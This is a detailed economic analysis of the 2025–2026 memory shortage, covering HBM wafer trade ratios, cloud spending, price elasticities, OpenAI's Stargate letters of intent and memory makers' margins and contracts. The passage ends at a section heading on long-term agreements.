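HBM is rarely used outside accelerators and similar processors because it is too expensive for phones and laptops and needs an interposer. When the designers' share rose from two-thirds to nine-tenths, they mostly displaced other accelerator designers, especially Chinese ones. Makers of consumer devices were affected indirectly, because memory makers moved wafers to HBM.

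Each designer also has to approve, or qualify, a maker's new HBM product before using it. The designer tests the stacks with its own processor and package, because one bad stack can ruin a whole package. Until the product passes, it can't ease that designer's shortage. Approval can take long enough to affect the whole market. Epoch AI lists changing approval dates for HBM3E among the reasons HBM sales grew so unevenly. World HBM revenue fell from about $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the next, during a boom, though the end of Chinese stockpiling must have contributed.

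Approval probably favors large designers. A memory maker has to commit engineers and sample stacks to each test, and it earns much more revenue from Nvidia than from a start-up that might order a few thousand stacks. There is little public evidence on how memory makers rank these requests.

Designers and memory makers settle most volumes about a year ahead. The maker has to assign DRAM wafers and stacking lines to a particular product long before it can deliver, and it wants a committed buyer because it can't easily sell a stack meant for a Blackwell accelerator to anyone else. Designers order early because makers won't have spare parts later. Nvidia told investors in 2025 that it was ordering ahead to secure components with long lead times.

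A company that arrives after these talks can offer a high price and still get very little HBM. A PC maker can usually bid for part of next quarter's memory output, but by mid-2025 the rest of that year's HBM output was already committed to other buyers. By May 2026 all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and the designers faced the same problem again with larger orders.

### The cloud companies behind the designers

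Epoch AI assigns HBM to the company that designs the accelerator, which often isn't the company that ends up owning it. The accelerators that Google and Amazon design, mainly for their own data centers, took about 14% of the world's HBM in 2025, and Nvidia's and AMD's took about 76%. If the large cloud companies bought half of Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators, they ended up with about 52% of the world's HBM, and if they bought 70%, with about 67%. These figures leave out the accelerators that Microsoft and Meta design, which Epoch AI doesn't track.

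Microsoft made $41 billion of capital investments in the three months to June 2026, according to its accounts. About two-thirds of that, roughly $27 billion, went to short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and CPUs.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That growth rate implies they invested about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, an annual pace of about $456 billion, compared with about $250 billion in all of 2024. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, after raising their plans considerably during the year.

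| Company | 2026 plan, as of January (billion dollars) | 2026 plan, as of October (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Source: Fitzgerald.

These sums cover much more than accelerators. About 35% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to data centers rather than to servers and networking equipment, and about a third of Amazon's total spending was outside its cloud business. The companies had spent $515 billion by the end of September, so they would need to spend another $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter to meet their plans.

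None of the four has given a spending total for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned investment for 2026. That suggests it is reserving supply for years ahead, although the commitments cover more than chips and memory.

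HBM costs little compared with these budgets. Even if every accelerator from the four designers had gone to the four cloud companies in 2025, the HBM inside would have cost about 7% of what the companies were investing at that year's third-quarter pace. Doubling the price of HBM would have raised their spending by only about 7%, provided the designers passed on no more than the extra cost. For a phone or laptop maker, DRAM can be up to 30% of the cost of parts, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. This difference largely explains why cloud companies respond so weakly to memory prices.

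They have also sold much of the capacity in advance. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported $678 billion of contracted commercial revenue that it had yet to earn, a large part of it from OpenAI. A cloud company with such contracts loses revenue when accelerators arrive late, so it has a strong reason to pay more for parts that arrive on time. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that newer contracts could reflect the higher cost of hardware.

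But buyers are getting closer to the limit of what they are willing to pay. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left over after capital investment, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. It was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. Meta invested $34.9 billion, more than half of the revenue reported in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Hood also said that Microsoft could quickly slow its purchases of GPUs and processors if demand weakened, because they have short lead times. Memory makers would then have new factories and fewer orders, as they did in 2022.

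### How much of the spending is higher prices

Some of the increase in investment reflects higher prices rather than more hardware. In April 2026 Microsoft expected to invest about $190 billion in the calendar year, including about $25 billion from higher component prices. For the quarter then under way, it expected to invest just over $40 billion, including about $5 billion from higher prices.

Microsoft has lowered its capital investment plan twice since April, but neither cut points to weaker demand. In July it reduced the figure to about $175 billion because it had extended the assumed life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years, an accounting change that means fewer of its future leases count as capital investment. In October it lowered the figure to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity.

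Meta, by contrast, has raised its investment plans. It had expected to invest $70–72 billion in 2025, Newsday reported, and the midpoint of its 2026 range is about twice that. Sharma and Kyal (2026) linked Meta's mid-year increase to its spending on AI data centers and computing capacity. Component prices are probably also a factor, since Meta buys from the same suppliers as Microsoft.

If higher prices made up the same 13% of all four companies' plans, they would account for about $95 billion of the $720–740 billion. That share is probably too high for Amazon, which also builds warehouses, and may be too low for a company that buys more memory than Microsoft. Either way, anyone who uses capital spending to measure demand for memory will count higher prices, which are an effect of the shortage, as part of its cause.

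Microsoft's $25 billion is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's estimate that memory would take 47% of the largest cloud companies' investment in 2026. At that rate, Microsoft would have spent about $89 billion of its $190 billion on memory. If memory prices had only doubled, the increase would have cost about $45 billion. Microsoft may buy less memory than TrendForce assumes, or may have measured the increase against prices that were already high when it made its plan. It may also have locked in some purchases earlier. Memory prices also kept rising after April.

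By October, ordinary servers were adding to the pressure along with accelerators. Microsoft CFO Amy Hood expected investment to grow faster in the first half of 2027, according to TMTPost's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长*. She attributed this to GPUs, delayed data center capacity, and conventional processors, whose cost now included more expensive memory and storage.

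## The shortage spreads to ordinary memory, autumn 2025 to spring 2026

Ordinary DRAM became scarce while cloud companies were still short of HBM. DRAM makers had 13 to 17 weeks of stock in late 2024, three to eight weeks by July 2025 and two to four weeks by October, according to TrendForce figures in Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis* (2025). Sales from stock probably hid the shortage for much of the year. Once stocks ran low, buyers had to compete for each month's output, and prices jumped.

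In late October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast for the fourth-quarter increase in ordinary DRAM contract prices from 8–13% to 18–23%. Micron's DRAM prices rose about 20% in the three months to November, while the number of bits it sold barely changed, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Samsung raised some server memory prices by up to 60% in November.

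The first quarter of 2026 was much worse for buyers, with contract prices for ordinary DRAM rising by around 90%, according to Matsuoka's *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026). Counterpoint had expected memory prices to rise 30% by the end of 2025 and perhaps another 20% in early 2026.

In May 2026, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) forecast that DRAM revenue would reach $618.7 billion that year, four times the 2025 figure. Micron expected the industry to ship only about 20% more bits. Together these figures imply an average price per bit about 3.4 times that of 2025.

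### The trade ratio

The trade ratio is the number of bits of ordinary DRAM that a maker gives up to produce one bit of HBM. For DDR5, it is about three. Most of the ratio arises because HBM dies are larger, since they need room for the vertical connections that pass through them. Fewer large dies fit on a wafer, and each is more likely to contain a defect.

Makers lose more dies in stacking. A simple formula combines these effects:

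trade ratio = relative die size ÷ (relative die yield × stacking yield)

Relative die size is the area of an HBM die divided by the area of a DDR5 die with the same capacity. Relative die yield is the share of HBM dies that work divided by the share of DDR5 dies that work. Stacking yield is the share of stacks that work after assembly.

Memory makers don't publish their yields, but plausible values give a ratio close to the usual one. If each of 12 layers joins the stack successfully 98% of the time, the stacking yield is 0.98^12, or about 78%. If the HBM die is also twice as large and its relative yield is 85%, the trade ratio is 2 ÷ (0.85 × 0.78), or about 3. With 16 layers, the stacking yield drops to 72% and the ratio rises to about 3.3. The base die at the bottom of the stack raises the ratio a little more if the memory maker produces it in its own factory, as Micron does for HBM4.

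Micron said in December 2025 that HBM took three times as much wafer capacity per bit as DDR5, and that this ratio would rise with each generation of HBM. By June 2026 the company was putting it at "more than three times", according to S&P Global (2026). The highest published figure is four times the capacity of standard DRAM, from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which put GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards, at 1.7 times, according to TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025).

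Suppose HBM's share of wafers rises from 15% to 23% and the total number of wafers stays the same. The wafers left for ordinary DRAM fall from 85 to 77 out of every 100, a cut of 9.4%. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.2, the price has to rise about 64% to reduce demand by that much, since (85 ÷ 77)^5 ≈ 1.64. If the elasticity is 0.1, the price has to rise about 169%.

The eight wafers that switched from DDR5 to HBM make 2.7 units of HBM instead of eight units of DDR5. If HBM needed no more wafer area per bit than DDR5, the same extra HBM would have taken only 2.7 wafers. Ordinary DRAM would then have lost 3.1% of its wafers, and at an elasticity of 0.2 its price would have risen 17% instead of 64%.

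Those elasticities are assumptions, but a forecast from the research firm Gartner suggests that they are about right or a little high. Pant's *Forecast* (2026) put the 2026 undersupply of DRAM at 6.3% and the price increase at 125%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.08. Pant also expected the price increase to cut the memory that phone and PC makers buy by 7%, which implies about 0.09. Both figures are rough, and the first is too low if the 6.3% counts only the shortfall left after buyers had already cut back.

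### How much capacity HBM takes

HBM uses about a fifth of the DRAM industry's wafers. The best published series is in TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (June 2026), which covers Samsung, SK hynix and Micron.

| Year | HBM share of DRAM wafers, year end | HBM share of DRAM bits | Implied trade ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
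| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

Source: TrendForce for the shares.

The last column is the ratio of HBM wafers to ordinary wafers divided by the ratio of HBM bits to ordinary bits. The results are below Micron's three to one, probably in part because ordinary DRAM includes older types with fewer bits per wafer than DDR5. Rounding in the percentages can also move the implied ratio by two or three tenths.

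Claims that memory makers have moved more than 90% of their capacity to HBM therefore overstate the share by a factor of about four. People may be confusing this figure with the share of the world's HBM that four accelerator designers buy, which is about 90%. Some shares also cover only part of a factory's output. In May 2024, for example, TrendForce forecast that HBM3E would make up 35% of advanced-process wafers by the end of that year.

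Matsuoka makes a looser claim, that the three makers were moving "the large majority of wafer capacity toward HBM and server products". Pant expected servers to take 38% of DRAM bits in 2026. At TrendForce's 2026 HBM share, HBM and server memory together would use about 55% of wafers if Pant's figure excludes HBM, or about 47% if it includes HBM. Both estimates are roughly half, and server memory makes up a large part of each.

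HBM's share of DRAM bits grew from 2% in 2023 to about 5% in 2024, according to TrendForce's *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025* (2024). TrendForce expected the share to pass 10% in 2025 but later estimated it at 8%.

Output of ordinary DRAM still grew in 2026. If total bits grew 20%, as Micron expected, and HBM's share of them rose from 8% to 9%, ordinary DRAM output grew about 19%. HBM slowed that growth. At a trade ratio of three, keeping HBM output at its 2025 level would have freed enough wafers to make nearly 8% more ordinary DRAM.

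Without that 8%, ordinary DRAM would cost about 45% more at an elasticity of 0.2, and about 110% more at 0.1. Even at the 0.08 implied by Gartner's forecast, the price would be about 2.5 times as high, still less than the 3.4-fold rise implied by TrendForce's revenue forecast. The calculation leaves out the effect of HBM's growth before 2026, and the 3.4-fold figure is an average that includes HBM. But the comparison suggests that a large part of the price rise came from growing demand for ordinary DRAM.

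Samsung announced in November 2025 that it would convert some flash memory production in South Korea to DRAM, according to *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), an analysis from a venture capital firm. Flash was also in short supply, so the conversion eased the DRAM shortage but worsened the flash shortage.

### Servers and old memory types

Server makers were buying more ordinary DRAM than suppliers had planned for. In the autumn of 2025, Micron expected server unit sales to grow 10% that year. By December it had raised that forecast to the high teens, and its estimate of growth in DRAM demand from the high teens to the low twenties.

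TrendForce attributed much of the new demand to AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps. An agent may call a model dozens of times for one task, and conventional processors (CPUs) have to schedule those calls, prepare the data and manage the memory. AI servers traditionally had one CPU for every eight GPUs. Newer designs have one for every four, and Nvidia's 72-GPU rack has one for every two.

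Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has 1.5 terabytes of ordinary DRAM beside each CPU, or 750 gigabytes per GPU, compared with 288 gigabytes of HBM per GPU. At a trade ratio of three, the HBM uses as much wafer capacity as 864 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Ordinary DRAM therefore accounts for nearly half of the wafer capacity used for the rack's memory. Even if HBM were as easy to make as DDR5, a cloud company buying these racks would put heavy pressure on the supply of phone and laptop memory.

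Long contexts add to the demand, because when a key-value cache doesn't fit in HBM, operators can keep it in server memory instead of recomputing it.

Demand for traditional servers was also strong, because AI agents gave them more work and many companies were due to replace old machines. In March 2026 Micron told investors that data centers would, for the first time, account for more than half of the industry's demand for memory bits that year, counting both DRAM and flash. It said a lack of memory was holding back sales of both AI and traditional servers.

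At the same time, memory makers were retiring DDR4, which many PCs, servers and industrial machines still used. Reuters reported that Samsung told customers in May 2024 that it would stop making one type of DDR4 in 2025. In June 2025 Micron said it would stop shipping DDR4 and its phone equivalent, LPDDR4, within six to nine months. CXMT also ended most of its DDR4 production, according to one of Reuters' sources.

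HBM was only one reason for leaving DDR4. CXMT and other Chinese makers were competing harder in cheaper types of memory, which pushed Samsung and SK hynix toward more profitable products, as Cyprus Mail's *Chip crunch* (2025) also reported. Retiring DDR4 would have reduced the supply of older memory even without an AI boom, though perhaps more slowly.

The makers misjudged the timing. Data centers and PCs were due for replacement, and phones sold better than expected. The end of support for Windows 10 also pushed people to buy new PCs, and Micron raised its forecast for 2025 PC sales growth from the mid-single digits to the high single digits. In September TrendForce expected prices to rise more in the fourth quarter for older types of DRAM than for newer ones. HBM doesn't directly explain that, because it competes mainly for advanced production lines.

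Samsung later reversed course and extended DDR4 production, two sources told Reuters. Micron saw strong demand for DDR4 from carmakers and industrial customers, and invested in long-term supply from its factory in Virginia.

Trade policy may have kept some older capacity out of use. When large memory makers upgrade, they usually sell their old machines to smaller companies, which use them to make cheaper memory. According to Burch, South Korean makers instead stored working machines because they feared US retaliation if the equipment went to companies with links to China. Burch doesn't estimate how much this reduced output.

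### Stockpiling and open-ended orders

In October 2025, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told Micron they would take as much memory as it could deliver, whatever the price. Reuters reported this, citing two people briefed on the talks. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to South Korea in October and November to lobby Samsung and SK hynix for supplies.

When some buyers refuse to cut back at any price, the others have to absorb the whole shortage. At a demand elasticity of 0.2, a 10% shortfall raises the price 69% if every buyer cuts back. If companies buying 40% of the output won't give up any of it, the buyers of the other 60% have to cut their purchases by a sixth, which requires a price rise of about 149%.

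TrendForce reported in *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding* (2025) that the cloud companies had also started to build up their stocks of server DDR5 in the third quarter, when they needed more AI servers than expected, and were already planning purchases for 2026 and 2027. Building up stocks can raise demand sharply for a short time. A company that raises its stock from four weeks of memory to eight over a 13-week quarter has to buy 17 weeks' worth, or 31% more than it uses. Its orders drop back once it has the extra stock, even if its use hasn't changed.

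Published figures don't separate the memory that cloud companies installed from the memory they stored. Memory makers can't tell from an open-ended order whether the buyer will install the memory or store it, so building a factory based on such an order is risky. A memory executive told Reuters that makers were wary of overbuilding because the new capacity could sit idle if the surge passed.

Smaller traders joined in. A DDR4 seller in Beijing told Reuters that she had hoarded 20,000 units because she expected prices to rise. In Shenzhen, distributors' quotes used to last a month but now expired within a day, or sometimes an hour. These traders probably had little effect on contract prices, because the spot market is much smaller than the contract market.

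### OpenAI's letters of intent

On October 1, 2025, OpenAI announced that Samsung and SK hynix would join Stargate, its program to build AI data centers. OpenAI (2025) said the two companies planned to increase production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". The announcement gave no price, delivery date or minimum purchase.

The number soon became the basis of a claim that OpenAI had bought 40% of the world's DRAM. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* compared the 900,000 wafers with an estimate by the research firm TechInsights that DRAM makers could start about 2.07 million wafers a month, which comes to 43%. But the 900,000 wafers were a target for the future, while the 2.07 million were capacity in 2025. A South Korean presidential adviser, Kim Yong-beom, said OpenAI was seeking the 900,000 wafers in 2029, as Burch reported.

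Samsung and SK hynix could not have supplied that much in 2025 without abandoning most of their other customers. Burch estimated capacity in early 2026 at about 680,000 wafers a month for Samsung and 620,000 for SK hynix, so the target equaled 69% of their combined capacity. SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said the target was about double the world's HBM production at the time. That implies production of about 450,000 HBM wafers a month, or 22% of TechInsights' total, reasonably close to TrendForce's 18%.

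Many people nevertheless blamed the letters for the price surge. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM* noted that they were not binding but argued that the market reacted as if they were. The letters may have frightened other buyers into ordering early. Cloud companies made their open-ended requests to Micron in the same month, but there is no public evidence that one led to the other.

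The timing suggests the letters OpenAI signed weren't the main cause. Makers' inventories had already fallen most of the way by July, and TrendForce dated the change in the market to the third quarter, before OpenAI signed anything. When TrendForce raised its price forecast in late October, it attributed the increase to cloud companies' data center expansion. The letters by themselves also didn't take any wafers from other buyers, because OpenAI hadn't ordered any.

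Burch suggested that OpenAI might be buying more than it needed so that people couldn't afford computers able to run AI models at home. He calculated that a 10-gigawatt cluster would need about 3 million wafers, less than 30% of the 10.8 million that 900,000 a month would provide in a year. His own assumptions of 3 million boards and half a wafer per board actually give 1.5 million wafers, which makes the gap larger. The more basic problem is that Burch treats a production target as a purchase contract. Without such a contract, OpenAI couldn't keep the memory from other buyers.

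A year later, the letters had led to some business. Samsung was reportedly supplying HBM4 for Jalapeño, the first accelerator OpenAI designed with Broadcom, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026). But there was no sign of an order near 900,000 wafers a month. Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, described the number as a production target, not a binding order.

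OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to South Korea at the end of October 2026 and met Chey and about 50 Samsung executives. Samsung said they had discussed AI technology, and neither Samsung nor SK announced a new memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. Jie saw the trip as an attempt to secure memory. By then Samsung had sold all its 2027 HBM production. SK hynix considered its production through 2029 effectively accounted for, including volumes it was still negotiating.

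### Server memory overtakes HBM

A common explanation of the shortage is that HBM is so profitable that makers neglect everything else. This was a reasonable account of 2024 and most of 2025. To compare the two products, a maker has to look at what it earns from a wafer:

HBM revenue per wafer ÷ DDR5 revenue per wafer = HBM price premium ÷ trade ratio

HBM's price premium is its price per gigabyte divided by DDR5's. At a trade ratio of three, HBM brings in more revenue per wafer than DDR5 only while that premium is above three.

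| Period | HBM price relative to DDR5 | HBM revenue per wafer relative to DDR5 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 5 times | 1.7 times |
| Second quarter of 2025 | More than 4 times | More than 1.3 times |
| End of 2026 (December 2025 forecast) | 1 to 2 times | 0.3 to 0.7 times |

Source: TrendForce for the prices. The last column assumes a trade ratio of three.

In mid-2025 HBM sold for four times as much per bit as DDR5, but its lead in revenue per wafer was small enough that a one-third rise in DDR5 prices would erase it. DDR5 prices rose by much more than that. If ordinary DRAM went up about 20% in the fourth quarter and 90% in the next, while HBM stayed at the same price, the ratio of HBM's price to DDR5's fell from 4 to about 1.75. A wafer of HBM then brought in less than 60% as much as a wafer of DDR5.

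In June 2026, TrendForce estimated from die sizes, yields and prices that a wafer used for 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules (RDIMMs) had brought in more revenue and profit in the first quarter than a wafer used for HBM. It had predicted this reversal in October 2025. HBM costs more to assemble and test, so it can become less profitable than DDR5 even while it still brings in more revenue per wafer.

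HBM prices lagged because memory makers and chip designers set them once a year. Nvidia began negotiating for 2026 supply in May 2025, when memory makers still had plenty of stock and buyers had more bargaining power. The first HBM3E prices for 2026 were therefore well below those of 2025. Makers later renegotiated some of these contracts, but in December TrendForce still expected the average HBM3E price to rise only slightly in 2026. Ordinary DRAM prices change at least every quarter, so they rose with the shortage.

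TrendForce reported in December 2025 that some makers were moving capacity back to DDR5, but it still expected HBM's share of wafers to rise from 18% to 22% over 2026. Margins alone would have reduced that share from early 2026, but makers had already promised much of their HBM output. Micron, for example, had agreed on the price and volume of its entire 2026 HBM supply by December 2025. Makers also had reason to keep large accelerator designers as customers, since they expected to charge them far more in 2027.

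Memory makers were still diverting wafers from other products to HBM in 2026, but more because of past commitments and expected future prices than current margins. Server memory was the most profitable use of the wafers they were free to reassign. Phone and PC makers looking for DRAM that spring were mainly losing out to companies that wanted DDR5 for their servers, often the same cloud companies whose accelerator orders had used up the HBM.

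By mid-2026, high DDR5 prices were also pushing up the price of HBM, because memory makers could threaten in their next HBM negotiations to make server memory instead. Jie reported that TrendForce expected the average price of HBM to rise 121% in 2027, partly because more of the HBM sold would be the expensive HBM4.

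## How prices, deposits and long contracts decided who got memory in 2026

TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) reported that the large cloud companies were relatively flexible about what they paid for DRAM in late 2025, so companies buying memory for other products had to raise their own offers to secure supply. I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* reported that in early 2026 TrendForce expected those companies to keep accepting higher prices to hold on to their allocations.

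### Why a higher price moves memory to cloud companies

Companies buy memory to put it into something else, so their response to its price depends on how their own customers respond to the price of the finished product. Economists call this derived demand. Suppose a product always contains the same amount of memory, and its maker passes any extra cost on to customers. When memory becomes 1% more expensive, the price of the product rises by 1% times memory's share of that price. Sales then fall by that increase times the elasticity of demand for the product, and memory purchases fall with them. This gives a simple rule:

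elasticity for memory = elasticity for the finished product × memory's share of its price

| | PC | Accelerator server |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of demand for the finished product | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Memory's share of its price | 25% | 10% |
| Elasticity of demand for memory | 0.375 | 0.10 |
| Fall in memory purchases if the price doubles | 23% | 7% |
| Fall in memory purchases if the price quadruples | 41% | 13% |

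The first two rows are assumptions. The last two come from 1 − p^(−e), where p is the new memory price divided by the old one and e is the elasticity for memory.

The rule understates the response to a large price increase, because memory's share of the product's price grows as memory gets more expensive. If the memory price doubles, the PC costs 25% more and its sales fall 28%, while the server costs 10% more and its sales fall 9%. Either way, PC makers cut back about three times as much as server buyers.

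Device makers also differ in how easily they can absorb higher memory prices. Counterpoint Research (2026) put memory, including storage, at just over 10% of the cost of parts in Apple's iPhone 17 Pro Max. For other flagship phones with 16 to 24 gigabytes of DRAM, it can be 20% or more. Memory's share of the retail price is smaller, since that price also covers profit, software and distribution. Apple should therefore be able to absorb an increase that would force a maker of cheap phones to cut its orders.

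PC and phone makers have probably cut back less than the table implies. Their shipments fell about 20%, TechRadar reported, while the average DRAM price roughly quadrupled. The elasticity would be about 0.16 if each device kept the same amount of memory, and higher if makers also put less memory into each device.

Memory's small share of costs explains cloud companies' low sensitivity to memory prices better in 2025 than in late 2026. TrendForce's estimate that memory would take 47% of the largest cloud companies' investment in 2026 may be too high, but it is far above the 10% in the table. At a 47% share and an elasticity of 1.0 for servers, cloud companies would be more sensitive to memory prices than the PC maker. Their elasticity for memory would stay at 0.10 only if their elasticity for servers were about 0.2. That is plausible because they have already sold much of their future computing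 capacity and could lose customers to rivals if they didn't install the servers.

Cloud demand was also growing quickly. Suppose device makers and server buyers each start with half of the world's DRAM and respond to price as in the first three rows of the table. If output grows 10% while server buyers want 50% more memory at the old price, the price has to rise 87% for purchases to match output. Server buyers end up with 41% more memory and device makers with 21% less, even though no memory maker has given anyone special treatment.

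### Price and volume in the third quarter

Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026 suggest that much of the rationing happened through price. DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier. The 4% rise in shipments that news reports often cite alongside this figure was over the previous quarter, as 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) specified.

Over the full year, shipments grew more than that. If they grew 20%, in line with Micron's forecast for 2026, the average price was 3.9 times as high as a year earlier. Even if they grew 30%, it was 3.6 times as high.

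TrendForce estimated that DRAM revenue rose 24.5% from the second quarter to the third. Shipments rose 4%, so the average price rose about 20%. It reached $1.90 per gigabit, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026). At the peak of the previous boom, in 2018, server modules cost about $1 per gigabit.

Flash memory followed the same pattern. Its revenue rose about 400% over the year while shipments grew 14%, according to Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, so the average price was about 4.4 times as high. HBM contains no flash, so competition from HBM for wafers can explain little of this increase. Samsung converted some flash lines to DRAM, but flash makers mostly gained by selling more storage drives for data centers. Samsung had 24% of flash shipments and 28% of revenue, while China's YMTC, which sells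 little for servers, had 16% of shipments and 13% of revenue. Samsung therefore earned about 44% more per bit than YMTC.

Counterpoint also expected servers to account for 56% of memory revenue in 2026, up from 37% in 2025 (The Korea Times, 2026). It expected the whole market to grow from 360 trillion to 1,500 trillion won. On these figures, spending on server memory would be 6.3 times its 2025 level, and spending on all other memory 2.9 times. If the price of that other memory rose 3.4-fold, as TrendForce's and Micron's forecasts imply for DRAM overall, its buyers would get about 14% fewer bits. The drop would be smaller if server memory prices rose faster than other memory prices.

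### What the makers earned

Memory prices in 2026 had little to do with the cost of making memory. Micron's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 87% in the three months to August, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). On average, its products sold for 7.7 times what they cost to make. In the year to August 2023, its production costs had exceeded its revenue.

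SK hynix's operating margin, which also subtracts costs such as research and administration, was 80% in the third quarter, with an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion (Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion, a margin of 72%. That includes its processor businesses, which analysts think are still losing money. If the analysts are right, Samsung's margin on memory was at least 76%.

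With costs at 20% of revenue, SK hynix could have halved its prices and still made a 60% margin. But lower prices would have left more buyers competing for the same number of chips that quarter, and SK hynix would have had to choose among them by some means other than price.

Carmakers and industrial customers seem to have kept their memory supply by paying much more for it, enough to match data center customers. Micron's unit for cars and embedded devices had a gross margin of 79% in the three months to May 2026, up from 26% a year earlier, according to results Micron published in June. If the unit's cost per bit stayed the same, its prices rose about 3.5-fold. Its revenue rose 4.1-fold, so on that assumption it shipped about a sixth more memory.

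### HBM went to those who had reserved it

HBM prices did far less to ration supply. Chip designers and memory makers had set many of them in annual talks before ordinary DRAM became expensive. In the second quarter of 2026, HBM cost less than a year earlier while ordinary DRAM prices surged, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. Counterpoint attributed the decline to cheaper HBM3E and HBM4 launch delays. Yet Micron's chief executive had called the gap between supply and demand for all DRAM, including HBM, the largest the company had seen, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DRAM prices surged 90-95%, memory suppliers booked two years out* (2026).

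The makers sold their 2027 output in the same way. SK hynix has agreed on volumes and prices with its main customers, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*. Samsung sold all of its 2027 HBM at its target price and customers keep asking for more, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. Those customers would buy more HBM at about the agreed price, so price alone doesn't balance supply and demand. A designer gets HBM by reserving it early and qualifying the maker's product for its accelerator.

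Early in 2026, HBM sold at a smaller markup over production cost than standard memory. SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, put the margin on HBM at around 60% and on standard memory at roughly 80%, according to TrendForce's *While DDR5 Margins Reportedly Surpass HBM* (2026). If both figures are gross margins, HBM sold for about 2.5 times its production cost and standard memory for about 5 times.

SK hynix expects its 2027 prices to narrow that gap considerably. TechRadar reported that Counterpoint research director MS Hwang expected HBM4 prices to approach $4 per gigabit, compared with about $2 for DRAM in general. At a trade ratio of three, a wafer of HBM4 would still bring in only about two-thirds as much revenue as a wafer of ordinary DRAM.

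Memory makers have a reason to supply HBM even on those terms, because their best customers need both HBM and DDR5. A cloud company that can't get HBM has to delay the whole server, including its DDR5. The South Korean trade publication The Elec observed that Micron was trying to supply complete sets of memory for AI servers instead of chasing the highest margin on each product.

### Buying without a long contract

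Companies that bought ordinary DRAM quarter by quarter had trouble planning. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $8.70 under contract in October 2025 and $48 eleven months later, as Herbst (2026) reported in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. That is an average increase of about 17% a month. At that rate, a PC maker that set its retail prices three months before buying the chips would have paid nearly 60% more than planned. Some suppliers also kept the right to adjust the price after delivery, so a buyer might not know the cost even after installing the chips.

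A contract didn't guarantee volume either. Gerry Chen, chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese seller of memory modules and storage, said in November that the company had contracts but couldn't get enough memory under them. It bought the rest on the spot market for 30% to 50% more. Chen expected the worst of the shortage to last until the middle of 2027.

Industry sources expected the leading manufacturers to cut DRAM supply by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters, according to *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026). The cut probably refers to the supply left for module makers, distributors and other customers without priority. It can't refer to total output, because SK hynix expected its DRAM shipments to grow by around 25% in the fourth quarter and TrendForce expected the industry's shipments to grow too.

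Even customers with long agreements could not always get more memory. Samsung said it had received more requests than expected from these customers to extend their agreements and increase the volumes, but had too little spare capacity to meet them.

Some buyers also had to pay long before delivery. In March, TrendForce described a plan that Samsung was reportedly negotiating with large technology companies. Customers would pay in advance for agreed volumes over three to five years. If they took less than agreed, Samsung would deduct the shortfall from the advance. Prices would stay linked to the spot market.

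Some companies that depended on the spot market did well. Team Group's gross margin rose from 42.8% in the second quarter to 49.3% in the third because it could pass on its costs and its inventory was gaining value. A company that builds memory into its own products and sells them at prices announced months earlier has neither advantage.

### What the long-term agreements contain

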